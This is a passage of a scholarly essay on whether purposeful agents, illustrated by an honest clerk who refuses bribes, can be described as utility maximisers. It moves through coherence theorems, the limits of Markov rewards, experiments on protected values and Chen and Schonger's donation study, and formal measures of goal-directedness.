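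In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step. A common claim is that certain theorems prove that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue strategies worse than others it could have followed. He found no theorem that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, shows that an agent has an expected utility function if its preferences meet certain axioms, but not that an agent that breaks the axioms will lose anything.

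The most doubtful axiom here is completeness, which requires that the agent can compare any two options. Suppose the clerk can't say whether she would rather work for a bank or a charity, and a raise of 10 at the bank wouldn't settle it. She holds an offer from the bank at 1,000, swaps it for the charity's offer, and then swaps that for an offer from the bank at 990. She had no preference against either swap, but she has lost 10. She can protect herself by refusing anything worse than what she has already given up. This rule stops the second swap, but she still can't compare the two employers, so no utility function represents her preferences.

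Some of Thornley's critics say that the mistake is harmless, because there is a theorem for agents whose preferences are complete and transitive, and it is reasonable to expect a capable agent to have complete preferences. Others say that "coherence theorem" was never meant so strictly, and covers any result of the form "if you aren't defeating your own purposes in this way, we can describe you in that way". Thornley can let people use the phrase as they like, but a theorem that fits only the loose definition doesn't support an argument that needs the strict one.

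Thornley's claim that some sensible agents have no utility function is compatible with Shah's claim that every agent maximises one. Shah means a function that reproduces what an agent does, while Thornley means one that represents what the agent prefers. A function that ranks the bank above the charity would misrepresent the clerk's preferences, because she doesn't prefer the bank. Someone who has never compared honesty with money, and sees no need to, is in a similar position. Weber described the value-rational person in much the same way, and the theorems don't show that such a person is making a mistake.

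### Attempts to put the content back

One way to stop the construction from fitting everything is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on how it came about. Some writers think this is how utility was always meant to be understood in the coherence arguments. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a world where each state and act fully determine the next state, and where only the state at some final time has value.

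Some policies fail this test, including the honest clerk's. If the final state consists of what is in the file and who has the money, she chose opposite final states from the same pair when she refused the bribe and accepted her aunt's present. A function fits both choices only if it gives the two states equal value. But a function that gives every state the same value fits any policy, so the test has to require that the policy do better than some alternative.

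But the page also carries the signer's name. If the name counts as part of the final state, a function that ranks "a false statement with the clerk's name on it" lowest fits both choices. We would then need a case where the act leaves no trace. Suppose the man offers to let her sign in ink that fades overnight, after which her colleague will sign in the same place. A clerk who cares only about the final state should take the money, while an honest clerk should refuse. Ranking only final states therefore restores some content, but how much depends on what the states include.

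Another way is to require that the utility function be simple. A policy picked at random from all those available for twenty statements needs an enormous table to describe it, and so does a utility function that copies the policy. An observer who insists on short descriptions can therefore say that such a policy has no goal. But "1 if it always twitches" is about as short as a description can be, so the requirement does not rule out the twitching device that raised the problem in the first place.

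Mindermann and Armstrong identified a further limit of simplicity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. An agent's behaviour depends on both what it wants and how well it pursues it, and an observer sees only the combined effect. The clerk may be a competent agent who wants to avoid false signatures. In principle, she could also want to produce them but always pick the worst means, or she could want nothing and simply follow a rule. These descriptions are of roughly equal length, so an observer can't identify the correct one by preferring short descriptions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* proposes looking for policies that do well under rewards attached to only a few states. This proposal belongs with measures that compare candidate goals.

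A third reply, Grace's (2021) *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a coherent creature might do anything, but argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goals. An agent that inconsistently pursues the outcomes it cares about gets less of what it wants, so it has a reason to become more consistent. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, also separates what coherence logically requires from the direction in which it may push agents. The argument is plausible for an agent that already cares about outcomes, but the twitching device doesn't, so it has no such reason to become more consistent.

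Training could make an AI system care about results. Developers often train these systems by grading the results of what they do, and a system that goes round in circles will get poor grades. Defenders of the coherence argument were still making this reply in 2026, and it is probably their best. Similarly, if an office dismisses every clerk who loses it money, the honest clerk will be among those dismissed, and after a few years the clerks who remain will look like maximisers of the firm's profit.

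But this reply changes the argument by relying on a fact about how developers train systems, whereas the theorems only describe what an agent will look like if it already cares about outcomes and pursues them well. People on both sides regard it as an open question how far future systems will care only about outcomes. *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay that is pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, lists "consequentialist preferences" among its author's disagreements with Yudkowsky.

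### Duties that no reward can express

The clearest evidence that a restriction restores content comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act to collect as much reward as possible. Many researchers assume that any goal can be expressed as a total of rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this assumption for "Markov" rewards, which depend on the present state, the act and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. It proves that for some sets of acceptable policies, no such reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

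A duty of fairness shows why. Two applicants with identical papers come to the clerk, one after the other, and fairness requires her to approve both or reject both. Let a and b be the rewards for approving and rejecting the first applicant, and c and d the rewards for approving and rejecting the second.

| | Approves the second | Rejects the second |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the first | a + c (fair) | a + d (unfair) |
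| Rejects the first | b + c (unfair) | b + d (fair) |

The two fair totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unfair totals. No choice of a, b, c and d can make both fair policies score higher than both unfair ones, because the fair totals would then add up to more. Abel and colleagues' own example requires an agent to act differently in two states, and the same arithmetic applies. They also mention an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

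*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) answers a closely related question by giving the exact condition under which some reward makes a given set of policies, and no others, optimal. Each state must have a list of permitted acts such that the set contains all the policies that always choose from these lists, and no others. Fairness fails this condition because whether the clerk may approve the second applicant depends on what she did with the first. A duty to choose between two applicants by tossing a coin also fails, because lists that let an agent do either act with some probability also let it do one of them every time.

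Honesty passes the test. The list contains only "refuse" when the statement is false, and it contains "sign" when the statement is true. A reward of 0 for acts on the list and −1 for all others makes exactly the honest policies optimal. Because this reward depends on the act as well as the state, it can express a duty that a ranking of final states couldn't. Duties that connect one act to another, and duties to leave a choice to chance, are harder to express this way.

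Abel and colleagues give another kind of example, in which an agent can never reach one of its states. They judge a policy by its expected total reward from the starting state, which doesn't depend on what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. So in an office where lives are never at stake, no reward can distinguish the clerk who would never sign from the clerk who would sign only to save a life. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates both examples and treats them as distinct. The example with the unreachable state seems less serious, because a designer can avoid the problem by judging policies at every state, including those the agent can't reach.

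These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also produced an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

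A designer can often avoid the limit by changing the reward or the state. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that several rewards together can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. Two rewards are enough for the fair clerk. One counts approvals of the first applicant minus approvals of the second, the other counts the reverse, and neither total may fall below zero.

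Alternatively, the designer can add memory to the state. "Second applicant, first one approved" and "second applicant, first one rejected" then become different states, each with its own list of permitted acts, and an ordinary reward is enough. If the state records the entire history, this becomes the construction that fits everything. Abel and colleagues left out rewards of that kind partly because the number of histories grows so fast with their length that an agent could hardly learn from them, which is a good practical reason but doesn't tell us what a goal is.

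In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), who all worked on the 2021 paper, point out that modern learning agents construct their own states from what they observe, instead of always using states chosen by a designer. They add that these states may never satisfy the Markov assumption, and argue that this assumption allowed the field to treat behaviour as purely instrumental, a matter only of maximising reward. If they are right, whether a duty counts as a goal for such an agent may depend on what the agent remembers.

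### The price of Mises's thesis

Mises's claim that everyone who acts pursues an end can now take several forms, depending on what the end may be about. In the table, "yes" means some function of the permitted kind gives the behaviour a higher score than the alternatives.

| What the function may depend on | Honest clerk | Fair clerk | Device that always twitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
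| The present state and act | Yes | No | Yes |
| The final state only | No | Yes | No |

(The last row assumes that the final state shows which applicants the clerk approved but not who signed the false statement, and that twitching leaves no mark on the world.)

If ends may concern whole histories, an observer can find a function that a person maximises whatever she does, so none of her future choices can refute Mises. But the answer in the top row is also "yes" for the device, and it would be "yes" for a hand that jerks back from a knife, which Mises expressly excluded from action. He can't keep that exclusion if maximising some function is enough to have an end.

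If ends must concern final states, Mises's thesis has content, and the honest clerk is a counterexample. The restriction in the middle row includes her, but it also includes the device and excludes the fair clerk, who is no less purposeful than she is. If a defender of Mises chose a different restriction for each person after seeing how that person behaved, the thesis would again fit everyone.

Mises's best reply is that an end is something a person has in mind, and that the device and the jerking hand have nothing in mind. He did hold that a person who acts must imagine a better state of affairs and expect to bring it about, and he thought we know what acting is from our own case. But an observer then needs to know what the clerk was thinking as well as what she did. If Mises may appeal to her thoughts, Weber may too, and she was thinking that it would be dishonest to sign.

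## Experiments on values people refuse to trade, 1997 to the present

The honest clerk is hypothetical, and Weber thought pure cases like hers were rare. Psychologists have looked for real examples, mostly by asking people what they would refuse to trade. Some economists have instead observed what people do with real money, which tests mixed motives better than pure ones.

### Protected values

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, used the term "protected" for values that people resist trading for others, especially for money. They proposed that such values come from rules about acts, so people care about taking part in a transaction and not only about its results. This is close to Weber's definition of value-rational action. Researchers typically identify protected values by describing an act, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, and asking whether great enough benefits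 would make it acceptable. Someone who says no benefit would be great enough has a protected value.

People with such values can sound much like the clerk. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, describe earlier findings about people for whom forests were a protected value. These people said they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if buying them would not affect the share price or anyone else's conduct. They thought it better not to buy even if someone else then bought the shares, so they rejected the replacement excuse. They also tended to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one.

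We would expect this insensitivity to quantity from a rule about acts. The clerk may think that a false statement about one invoice is as dishonest as a false statement about a hundred. But people who had not thought about the size of the forest might give the same answer. *Protected values and omission bias*, a 1999 paper by Ritov and Baron, also found a weak tendency for people with protected values to disregard the *number* of acts. A duty doesn't require this, since a clerk who must not sign falsehoods does wrong twice if she signs two.

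The insensitivity may also depend on how researchers measure preferences. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, used two methods. One reproduced the earlier result, but with the other, people with protected values were *more* sensitive to quantity than other participants.

Researchers also disagree about whether protected values mainly forbid acts. Baron and Leshner asked 63 people questions such as how many species they would be willing to make extinct to save twenty. Those with more protected values tended to accept less harm from their own acts (a correlation of −0.35), much as Nozick's side constraints would require. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) found the opposite with environmental scenarios. Participants with protected values preferred acting to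 doing nothing, and were more likely to feel obliged to act than forbidden to. Weber's category covers both, since duty may require the clerk to expose a fraud as well as to refuse to take part in it.

### Objections to weighing and to payment

Some evidence suggests that people object to even weighing a duty against money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that people responded with moral outrage to trade-offs that put a price on sacred values. In one scenario, a hospital administrator has to choose between saving a sick boy and saving the hospital a million dollars. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between two sick boys, long deliberation improved their opinion of him.

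Mises would say that the administrator who saves the boy has ranked the boy's life above the money, however long he took to decide. The readers objected that he had treated the ranking as an open question. They also showed what Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing, a wish to reaffirm their own values after just reading about the trade-off. But the readers were reacting to someone else's conduct, and people may condemn others for weighing such trade-offs when they do the same themselves.

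In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported experiments with Israeli settlers and with Palestinians. Each participant read about a hypothetical peace deal in which their own side would give up something many of its members held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some versions added a material incentive, such as money. Among people who held the issue sacred, the incentive increased anger and support for violent opposition. A symbolic concession by the other side, on something it held sacred, reduced both.

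The usual models of an absolute duty don't predict this, because the incentive should make no difference whether the duty is a lexicographic preference or a constraint. The result makes sense if the money changes what the act is, so that people who might have given up land for peace think they are now selling it. Similarly, the clerk might be angrier about an offer of 6,000 than one of 1,000, although she would refuse both.

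The deals were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by opposing them. *What Sustains Wars*, a later article from the same line of research, nonetheless concludes that attempts to buy off devoted adversaries could well backfire. It also allows that calculation may play a large part in such conflicts. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, which studied supporters of the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba, makes the weaker claim that incentives are less effective where sacred values are at stake. A constraint could explain why incentives are less effective, but not why they would backfire.

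### Small harms and unlikely ones

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people who say "never" have not thought very hard about it. They read descriptions of thirteen acts to 50 students, who called 57 per cent of the acts unacceptable whatever the benefits. An interviewer then asked the students to imagine benefits that would justify the acts they had rejected. The students could do this in about half the cases, but they withdrew only about a tenth of their original refusals.

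In a later experiment, some participants had to look for such benefits for half of the items. The share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and barely changed on the others. In another experiment, people imagined being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes that they had said they would protect. In two thirds of cases, they didn't consider it immoral to cut either one.

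The most damaging evidence concerns risk. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat, given various benefits, harms and probabilities. The harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species. Baron and Leshner counted people as having a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then. The table gives the percentage of cases in which people approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

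| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86 | 43 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72 | 28 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 34 | 8 |

Someone with a lexicographic preference for avoiding the harm would never approve the wheat, since she can avoid every risk by saying no. Yet people with protected values approved it in 43 per cent of cases when the harm was very unlikely. They may have ignored risks below some threshold, treating one chance in ten million as zero.

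Baron and Leshner tested this explanation in a further experiment, with 52 people, that varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. People with protected values accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single instance of harm more than half the time. They became less willing as the number of instances rose to 125, and the effect was about as large as for ordinary values. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". A heavy but finite penalty can explain why the number of instances mattered, which a threshold for probability can't, so these people behaved more like the clerk whom Huemer recommends than like Weber's.

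The experiments are compatible with the clerk's refusal, because their questions concerned policies with harmful side effects, and permitting a small risk of harm is different from doing the harm oneself. The clerk could approve a new filing system, knowing that it slightly increases the chance that someone will sign a falsehood, and still refuse to sign one. People also kept most of their refusals even after being asked for counterexamples.

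### Talk and money

All this evidence consists of what people say, and people can say "never" without giving anything up. They may even benefit from saying it. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* compared people who rejected a harmful act in a moral dilemma with people who accepted it because of its results. Other players expected those who rejected it to be more trustworthy in a game with real money than they turned out to be. So people have a reason to profess absolute values whether or not they hold them.

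Baron and Leshner thought that protected values were not mere posturing, and cited one of Baron and Spranca's experiments in support. But they said their results don't help to predict behaviour. A person may sincerely value endangered species and still buy products that harm them, and may feel guilty for it. The clerk in the example gave up 1,000, which is better evidence of what the clerk values than any questionnaire.

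*The price of your soul*, a brain-imaging study, came close to her case. The researchers offered people up to 100 dollars to sign a statement that contradicted something they believed, and let them refuse to sell their signature at any price. When people considered the values they would not sell, they had more activity in brain regions that the researchers associate with retrieving rules. The researchers concluded that people process such values as duties rather than as costs and benefits.

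This is weak evidence about how people reason, because a brain region can have several functions. Like the clerk's refusal, turning down 100 dollars shows only that the person's price, if they have one, is above 100 dollars. A researcher could raise the offer, but no budget is large enough to establish that someone would refuse "whatever the consequences".

### Varying the chance that a choice takes effect

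In *Social preferences or sacred values* (2022), the economists Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger gave people money and asked how much they would donate to a charity, but varied the probability that the decision would take effect. This test doesn't depend on ever larger offers.

Let p be that probability, w the sum a donor starts with and d the amount she decides to give. If her decision doesn't take effect, the charity receives a fixed amount k instead. Suppose that she cares only about outcomes, meaning what she keeps and what the charity gets, and that v measures how much she values each outcome. Her expected utility is

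p × v(w − d, d) + (1 − p) × v(w − k, k)

Her decision d appears only in the first term, which is multiplied by p, so whichever d is best when p is 1 is also best when p is 0.01. In their supplement, Chen and Schonger prove that this holds even for people who violate expected utility theory, as real people often do, provided that their preferences respect stochastic dominance.

Now suppose she cares only about the act. She gives what her duty requires, whatever p is. If her duty permits several amounts, she can choose among them by their outcomes, and that choice doesn't depend on p either.

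A donor who cares about both is different. Let f be the value of the money she keeps and b(d) the value, to her, of deciding to give d. She maximises

p × f(w − d) + (1 − p) × f(w − k) + b(d)

At the best d, one more franc adds as much to b as it is expected to cost her:

b′(d) = p × f′(w − d)

When p falls, deciding to give another franc has a lower expected cost but the same moral value, so she decides to give more. For example, if each franc she keeps is worth 1 and b(d) is 4 × ln(1 + d), the condition becomes 4/(1 + d) = p. Out of 20 francs, she then decides to give 3 if her decision is certain to take effect, 7 if the chance is one half and 15 if it is one quarter.

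The direction of the change depends on the two motives adding together in this way, and Chen and Schonger show that more complicated preferences can reverse it. But a change in either direction rules out both caring only about outcomes and caring only about the act.

### The shredder and the results

Chen and Schonger's first experiment took place in Zurich. Participants aged 18 to 30 decided how much of 20 francs (10 in one session) to give to Doctors Without Borders. They wrote the amount on a sheet and sealed it in an envelope. The experimenters then spun a wheel in front of everyone and shredded the envelopes of those whose decisions were not to take effect, so nobody else learned what those people had written. Each participant knew beforehand whether their decision had a 15 in 16 or a 3 in 16 chance of taking effect.

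On average, people gave 25 per cent of their money to charity when their decision had a high chance of taking effect and 38 per cent when the chance was low. If the decision didn't take effect, the charity would get nothing from some participants and the whole sum from others.

| If the decision doesn't take effect | Given at 15 in 16 | Given at 3 in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The charity gets nothing | 28% | 40% |
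| The charity gets everything | 20% | 34% |

This comparison tests a rival explanation, that some people may want the charity to receive a certain amount on average. When their decision is unlikely to count, these people should write down more if the charity would otherwise get nothing, to make up for the shortfall, and less if it would otherwise get everything. But donations rose in both rows. Chen and Schonger also checked whether people thought less carefully when their decision was unlikely to count, and found that they spent about the same time on it.

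The result is statistically weak. The data come from only 71 of the 264 participants, those whose envelopes the experimenters opened, and the estimated effect of the probability was significant only at the 10 per cent level. A comparison of medians gave a p-value of 0.04. In a second experiment, 902 people recruited online could share 50 cents with the Red Cross. Average donations rose steadily from 18 per cent when the decision was certain to take effect to 27 per cent when the chance was 1 in 100. The effect was significant at the 5 per cent level, but only at the 10 per cent level after adjusting for the participants' backgrounds and the amount k. The probability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in donations.

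Online, the experimenters could read every decision, including those that never took effect. A participant who wanted to look generous to them would get that benefit at every probability, so her wish would enter the formula exactly as b(d) does. The shredder in Zurich solved this problem, but a donor who wrote down 15 francs could still remember it and think well of herself after the machine destroyed the paper. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty in principle, but their experiment can't separate the two without something like the pill that removes guilt.

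### The clerk's envelope

The same test works for a bribe. The clerk signs a false statement or leaves it unsigned, seals it in an envelope, and watches someone spin a wheel to determine whether her decision counts. If it counts, someone opens the envelope, and she gets 1,000 if she signed. Otherwise, the envelope is shredded, the colleague signs a fresh copy, and the clerk gets nothing. Suppose each unit of money is worth 1 to her, and any penalty for signing applies whether or not anyone opens the envelope.

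| | Certain to take effect | One chance in five |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the money | Signs | Signs |
| Penalty of 300 for signing | Signs | Refuses |
| Penalty of 1,000,000 for signing | Refuses | Refuses |
| Would never sign | Refuses | Refuses |

The test identifies only the clerk with the penalty of 300, because a one-in-five chance of the bribe is worth 200 to her, which is less than the penalty. The last two clerks give the same answers, so the test can detect a mixture of motives but can't show that a motive is pure. An outcome-minded clerk who feared the auditors would also refuse both times if she risked punishment only when someone opened the envelope and the expected punishment outweighed the bribe.

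The test also depends on what the clerk objects to. If she refuses because a false statement would deceive its readers, the harm she wants to avoid becomes less likely along with the bribe, because a shredded sheet deceives nobody. If she weighs the two against each other, she makes the same choice at every probability, and the test would classify her as caring only about outcomes. The test identifies people who object to the signing itself, even if no one will ever read the paper.

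### Mixed motives

If everyone cared only about outcomes or only about acts, changing the probability wouldn't change anyone's decision, and the average would stay the same. So if Chen and Schonger's results are sound, at least some people have both motives. But each participant made one decision at one probability, so the experiment can't show how many had only one motive, or which ones. Asking each person to decide at several probabilities would help, but they might guess what the experimenter wanted to see.

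Two other experiments are consistent with mixed motives, although neither repeats the envelope test. *When do the expectations of others matter* gave 60 people several chances to return a wallet, varying what its owner expected and the probability that returning it would restore the loss. Twenty-eight never returned it, two always did, and the other 30 changed their choice between rounds. Overall, participants returned it in 30 per cent of cases when restoration was certain and in about 22 per cent when it wasn't. This reverses Chen and Schonger's pattern, but it doesn't contradict them if returning the wallet costs the same even when restoration fails, because uncertainty then reduces only the expected benefit to the owner.

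*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* asked people how many civilians it would be right to sacrifice in a war to save a larger number of soldiers, in 21 scenarios with different human costs. Many chose a compromise, and their judgments largely satisfied the consistency conditions that economists apply to shoppers. These people were weighing one moral value against another, as Mises thought everyone does. But their answers were hypothetical, and the scenarios allowed compromises, which makes weighing easier than in the clerk's case, where the only options are to sign the statement or refuse.

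Chen and Schonger's argument is also a reason to distrust the surveys of protected values. In a questionnaire, p is zero because nobody will act on the answer. A person with mixed motives can then give the dutiful answer without expecting to lose anything, and will look just like someone who would refuse any sum. The surveys therefore probably overstate how many people treat a value as absolute, and even so, many of the people they counted gave way when the harm was small or unlikely.

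This agrees with Weber's view that pure cases are rare, but it doesn't fit easily with a version of Mises's thesis in which people care only about what follows from their acts. Mises could still count "having decided to give 15 francs" as one of the results a donor seeks, but that would again make the thesis harder to refute. The experiments don't rule out the clerk who would never sign. To tell her from the clerk with a penalty of 1,000,000, an experimenter would have to offer them both more than 1,000,000.

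## Formal definitions of a goal-directed agent, 2018 to 2026

Nobody will offer the clerk more than 1,000,000, so an observer must judge whether she is pursuing a goal from the choices she does face. Dennett thought this could be enough, because we may credit a thing with beliefs and goals when that helps us predict it. He called this the "intentional stance". In the "physical stance", we predict its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics.

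*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives examples of where each stance works better. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground wouldn't explain its path. For the neural network in the Go program AlphaGo, the mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and useful, even if the network only reacts to the current position. Dennett's thermostat is borderline, because "start heating below the set temperature" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature".

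The honest clerk seems close to the thermostat, because the rule "refuse to sign falsehoods" is about as simple as the goal "avoid having signed a falsehood."

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. The observer compares two families of hypotheses about a system. A "device" hypothesis states directly how the system responds to what it observes. An "agent" hypothesis names a goal, works out which acts serve it best, and supposes that the system chooses one of them except when it makes a mistake. The observer doesn't know how often it makes mistakes, so she averages over every possible error rate. If she starts with even odds, then

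P(agent) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>)

where M<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the agent hypotheses together gave to the observed behaviour, and M<sub>d</sub> is the probability that the device hypotheses gave to it.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses predicted the triangle's path better than the device hypotheses when it went straight to the magenta balloon. They also predicted it better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36, because even a clumsy route to a distant balloon is hard to explain as a set of reactions. The device hypotheses did much better when the triangle went in circles or turned whenever it met a wall.

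Suppose the clerk has signed ten true statements and refused ten false ones. The device hypotheses distinguish between two situations, true statements and false ones, and the observer starts with no idea how often she signs in each. Averaged over all possible signing rates, the probability of ten signatures in a row is 1/11, and so is the probability of ten refusals, so the probability of the whole record is 1/121. If her goal is to sign exactly the true statements, she made the best choice all twenty times, which has a probability of 1/21 when averaged over all possible error rates.

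If the observer divides her confidence equally between honesty and making money from fees, M<sub>g</sub> is about 1/42, because the goal of making money predicts the record very badly, and the probability that the clerk is an agent is 74 per cent. It falls to 54 per cent if honesty is one of five candidate goals and the other four predict the record badly, and to 49 per cent if it is one of six. An observer who thinks that people only want money puts the probability at about one in 32,000. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer, and call it a subjective probability.

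The observer learns nothing from a single refusal, because it has a probability of one half under each family. Kenton and colleagues raise this as a general criticism of the method, arguing that when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, no description of the system can be much shorter than the choice itself.

The goal hypothesis predicts the clerk's record over twenty statements better because it needs only one error rate, while the device hypotheses require separate estimates of how she treats true and false statements. Its advantage grows if they also require separate estimates for invoices, contracts, letters, receipts and affidavits. With two statements in each of the ten resulting situations, her record has a probability of 1 in 59,049 under the device hypotheses and 1 in 21 under the goal hypothesis. But an observer could include the device "refuse anything false", which covers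 all ten situations at once, and most of the advantage would disappear.

In the most general version of the method, the observer considers every device that a computer program could describe and gives shorter programs more weight. One can then turn any agent into a device by adding a program that computes what the agent would do, so the device description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of that program. Conversely, any system can be described as an agent. The utility functions cover whole histories, including the system's own acts, so they allow honesty as a goal but also allow the construction that makes everything a maximiser. Orseau and colleagues saw that everything might look like an agent if the method penalised devices for computing time but did not penalise agents for planning. They suggested compensating with an extra penalty for complicated goals.

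Their grid experiments avoided the problem because the only candidate goals were the four balloons. This restriction also weakens their conclusion about the triangle that turned at walls. They remark that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but "avoid walls" wasn't a candidate goal, so the experiment doesn't show that a mechanical description is better than that one. A goal-based description of an honest clerk would have lost to a mechanical one in the same way if the observer had considered only four things that money can buy.

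### Adapting to different effects

Kenton and colleagues also objected that the method uses only a system's actual behavior. It might therefore classify a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent that wants to stop the water. Their own definition instead depends on what a system would do if its actions had different effects.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and gives the mouse time to find out, the mouse starts going left. It also changes direction if the ice usually carries it the wrong way.

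Two further checks establish what the mouse is after.

1. The experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so position was only a means. It values the cheese for its own sake if it responds to changes in the cheese even when the cheese has no further effects.
2. The experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to everything. If it still changed its behaviour when the cheese moved, something other than the effects of its choice would be responsible.

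The clerk who would never sign still refuses if the colleague leaves and her refusal would keep the false statement out of the file. This proves little, because the change gives her an extra reason to refuse. But she also refuses if doing so would cost her 10,000 as well as the bribe, or if signing would stop dozens of other false signatures. Since her policy doesn't respond to what happens to the money or the file, she isn't an agent with respect to either. The clerk who refuses bribes below 5,000 is an agent, because she changes her policy towards the same statement when the payment rises to 6,000.

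The strictest clerk does sign if she learns that the statement is true. This changes her act but not her policy, which was always to sign true statements and refuse false ones. Kenton and colleagues count only changes of policy. They start from Dennett's idea that agents are systems "moved by reasons", then interpret a reason as an outcome that the agent expects and wants. This interpretation leaves out the clerk's reason for refusing, which is that the statement is false.

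Her policy could change if the meaning of a signature changed. Suppose the office announces that a signature now records only that the clerk has seen the page, and she begins to sign false statements as well as true ones. We could represent this by adding a variable for whether she has vouched for a falsehood, and letting the office's convention determine how that variable depends on her signature. Her policy responds to a change in the convention, so she is an agent after all, and she values not vouching for falsehoods.

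It is less clear whether we may add that variable. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one excludes a value of another. This rules out "she has not signed" as a separate result of the decision to sign or refuse. "She has vouched for a falsehood" meets the condition, since under another convention she could sign without vouching. But under the existing convention, to sign is to vouch. The vouching doesn't come after the signing in the way that eating cheese comes after walking to it, and many people would hesitate to call it an effect of signing.

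If we allow it, the test still rules some things out, unlike the construction over whole histories. The device that always twitches still fails, because it would go on twitching whatever its twitches did or meant. The clerk passes because she would notice a change in at least one feature of signing.

Kenton and colleagues say that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out the thing an agent values, the procedure identifies the immediate causes of that thing as what the agent values. For example, a clerk who refuses to falsify a page because she fears prison would appear to value an honest page for its own sake if the model left out prison.

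They found another gap in cases where two people's decisions each affect the other's interests. A clerk whose known policy of refusing bribes keeps people from bothering her with them is in roughly this position. No single refusal has this effect, since the man at her desk has already decided to come. In such cases, their procedure fails to recognise the decision as a decision.

The result of the test can also depend on whether it includes the process that produced a system. The thermostat fails alone but passes together with its designers, because they would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. Kenton and colleagues say the same of AI systems that learn by trial and error, since the training process adapts to changes in the environment while the finished policy usually doesn't. By the same reasoning, if the clerk's parents taught her never to sign falsehoods because honest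 clerks do better in life, the clerk and her parents together may be an agent with an ordinary goal. This explains why she has the rule, but she no longer has to believe that following it will benefit her.

### Scoring candidate goals

MacDermott and colleagues returned to prediction, but gave each candidate goal a score instead of dividing systems into agents and devices. For a single decision, the calculation starts with a formula for what someone pursuing the goal would probably do:

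P<sub>β</sub>(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′, s))

Here s is the situation, EU(d, s) is the expected utility of option d in that situation, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures how well the agent pursues the goal. When β is zero, the agent picks at random, and as β grows, it picks the best option more reliably. The observer uses this formula because it describes the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so she assumes no more than she has to.

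The score is how much better the formula predicts the observed choices than a random guess, at whichever β predicts best:

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[ln P<sub>β</sub>(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of options and MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". A mouse that walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 for wanting cheese, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

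MacDermott and colleagues prove three things about the score.

- It stays the same if someone multiplies the utility function by any number except zero, or adds a constant to it.
- It is never negative. It is zero for a policy of choosing at random, and reaches its maximum when the policy is the only best one for the goal.
- It is zero when the decision has no causal influence on what the goal is about. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the goal predicts nothing beyond a random guess.

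The clerk therefore scores zero for keeping false statements out of the file, but the first two results show that a tiny change in the situation can change this score greatly. If there is one chance in a million that the colleague is away, and the clerk must decide without knowing, refusing is the only optimal policy for keeping the file clean. Her score for that goal rises to 0.69, the same as if the file depended entirely on her.

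The number in the first result may also be negative, which turns "more money" into "less money". MacDermott and colleagues let β be negative too, so a policy that always makes the worst choice for a goal scores as high as one that always makes the best. They defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely the policy's performance is to be an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance, but for simplicity they don't.

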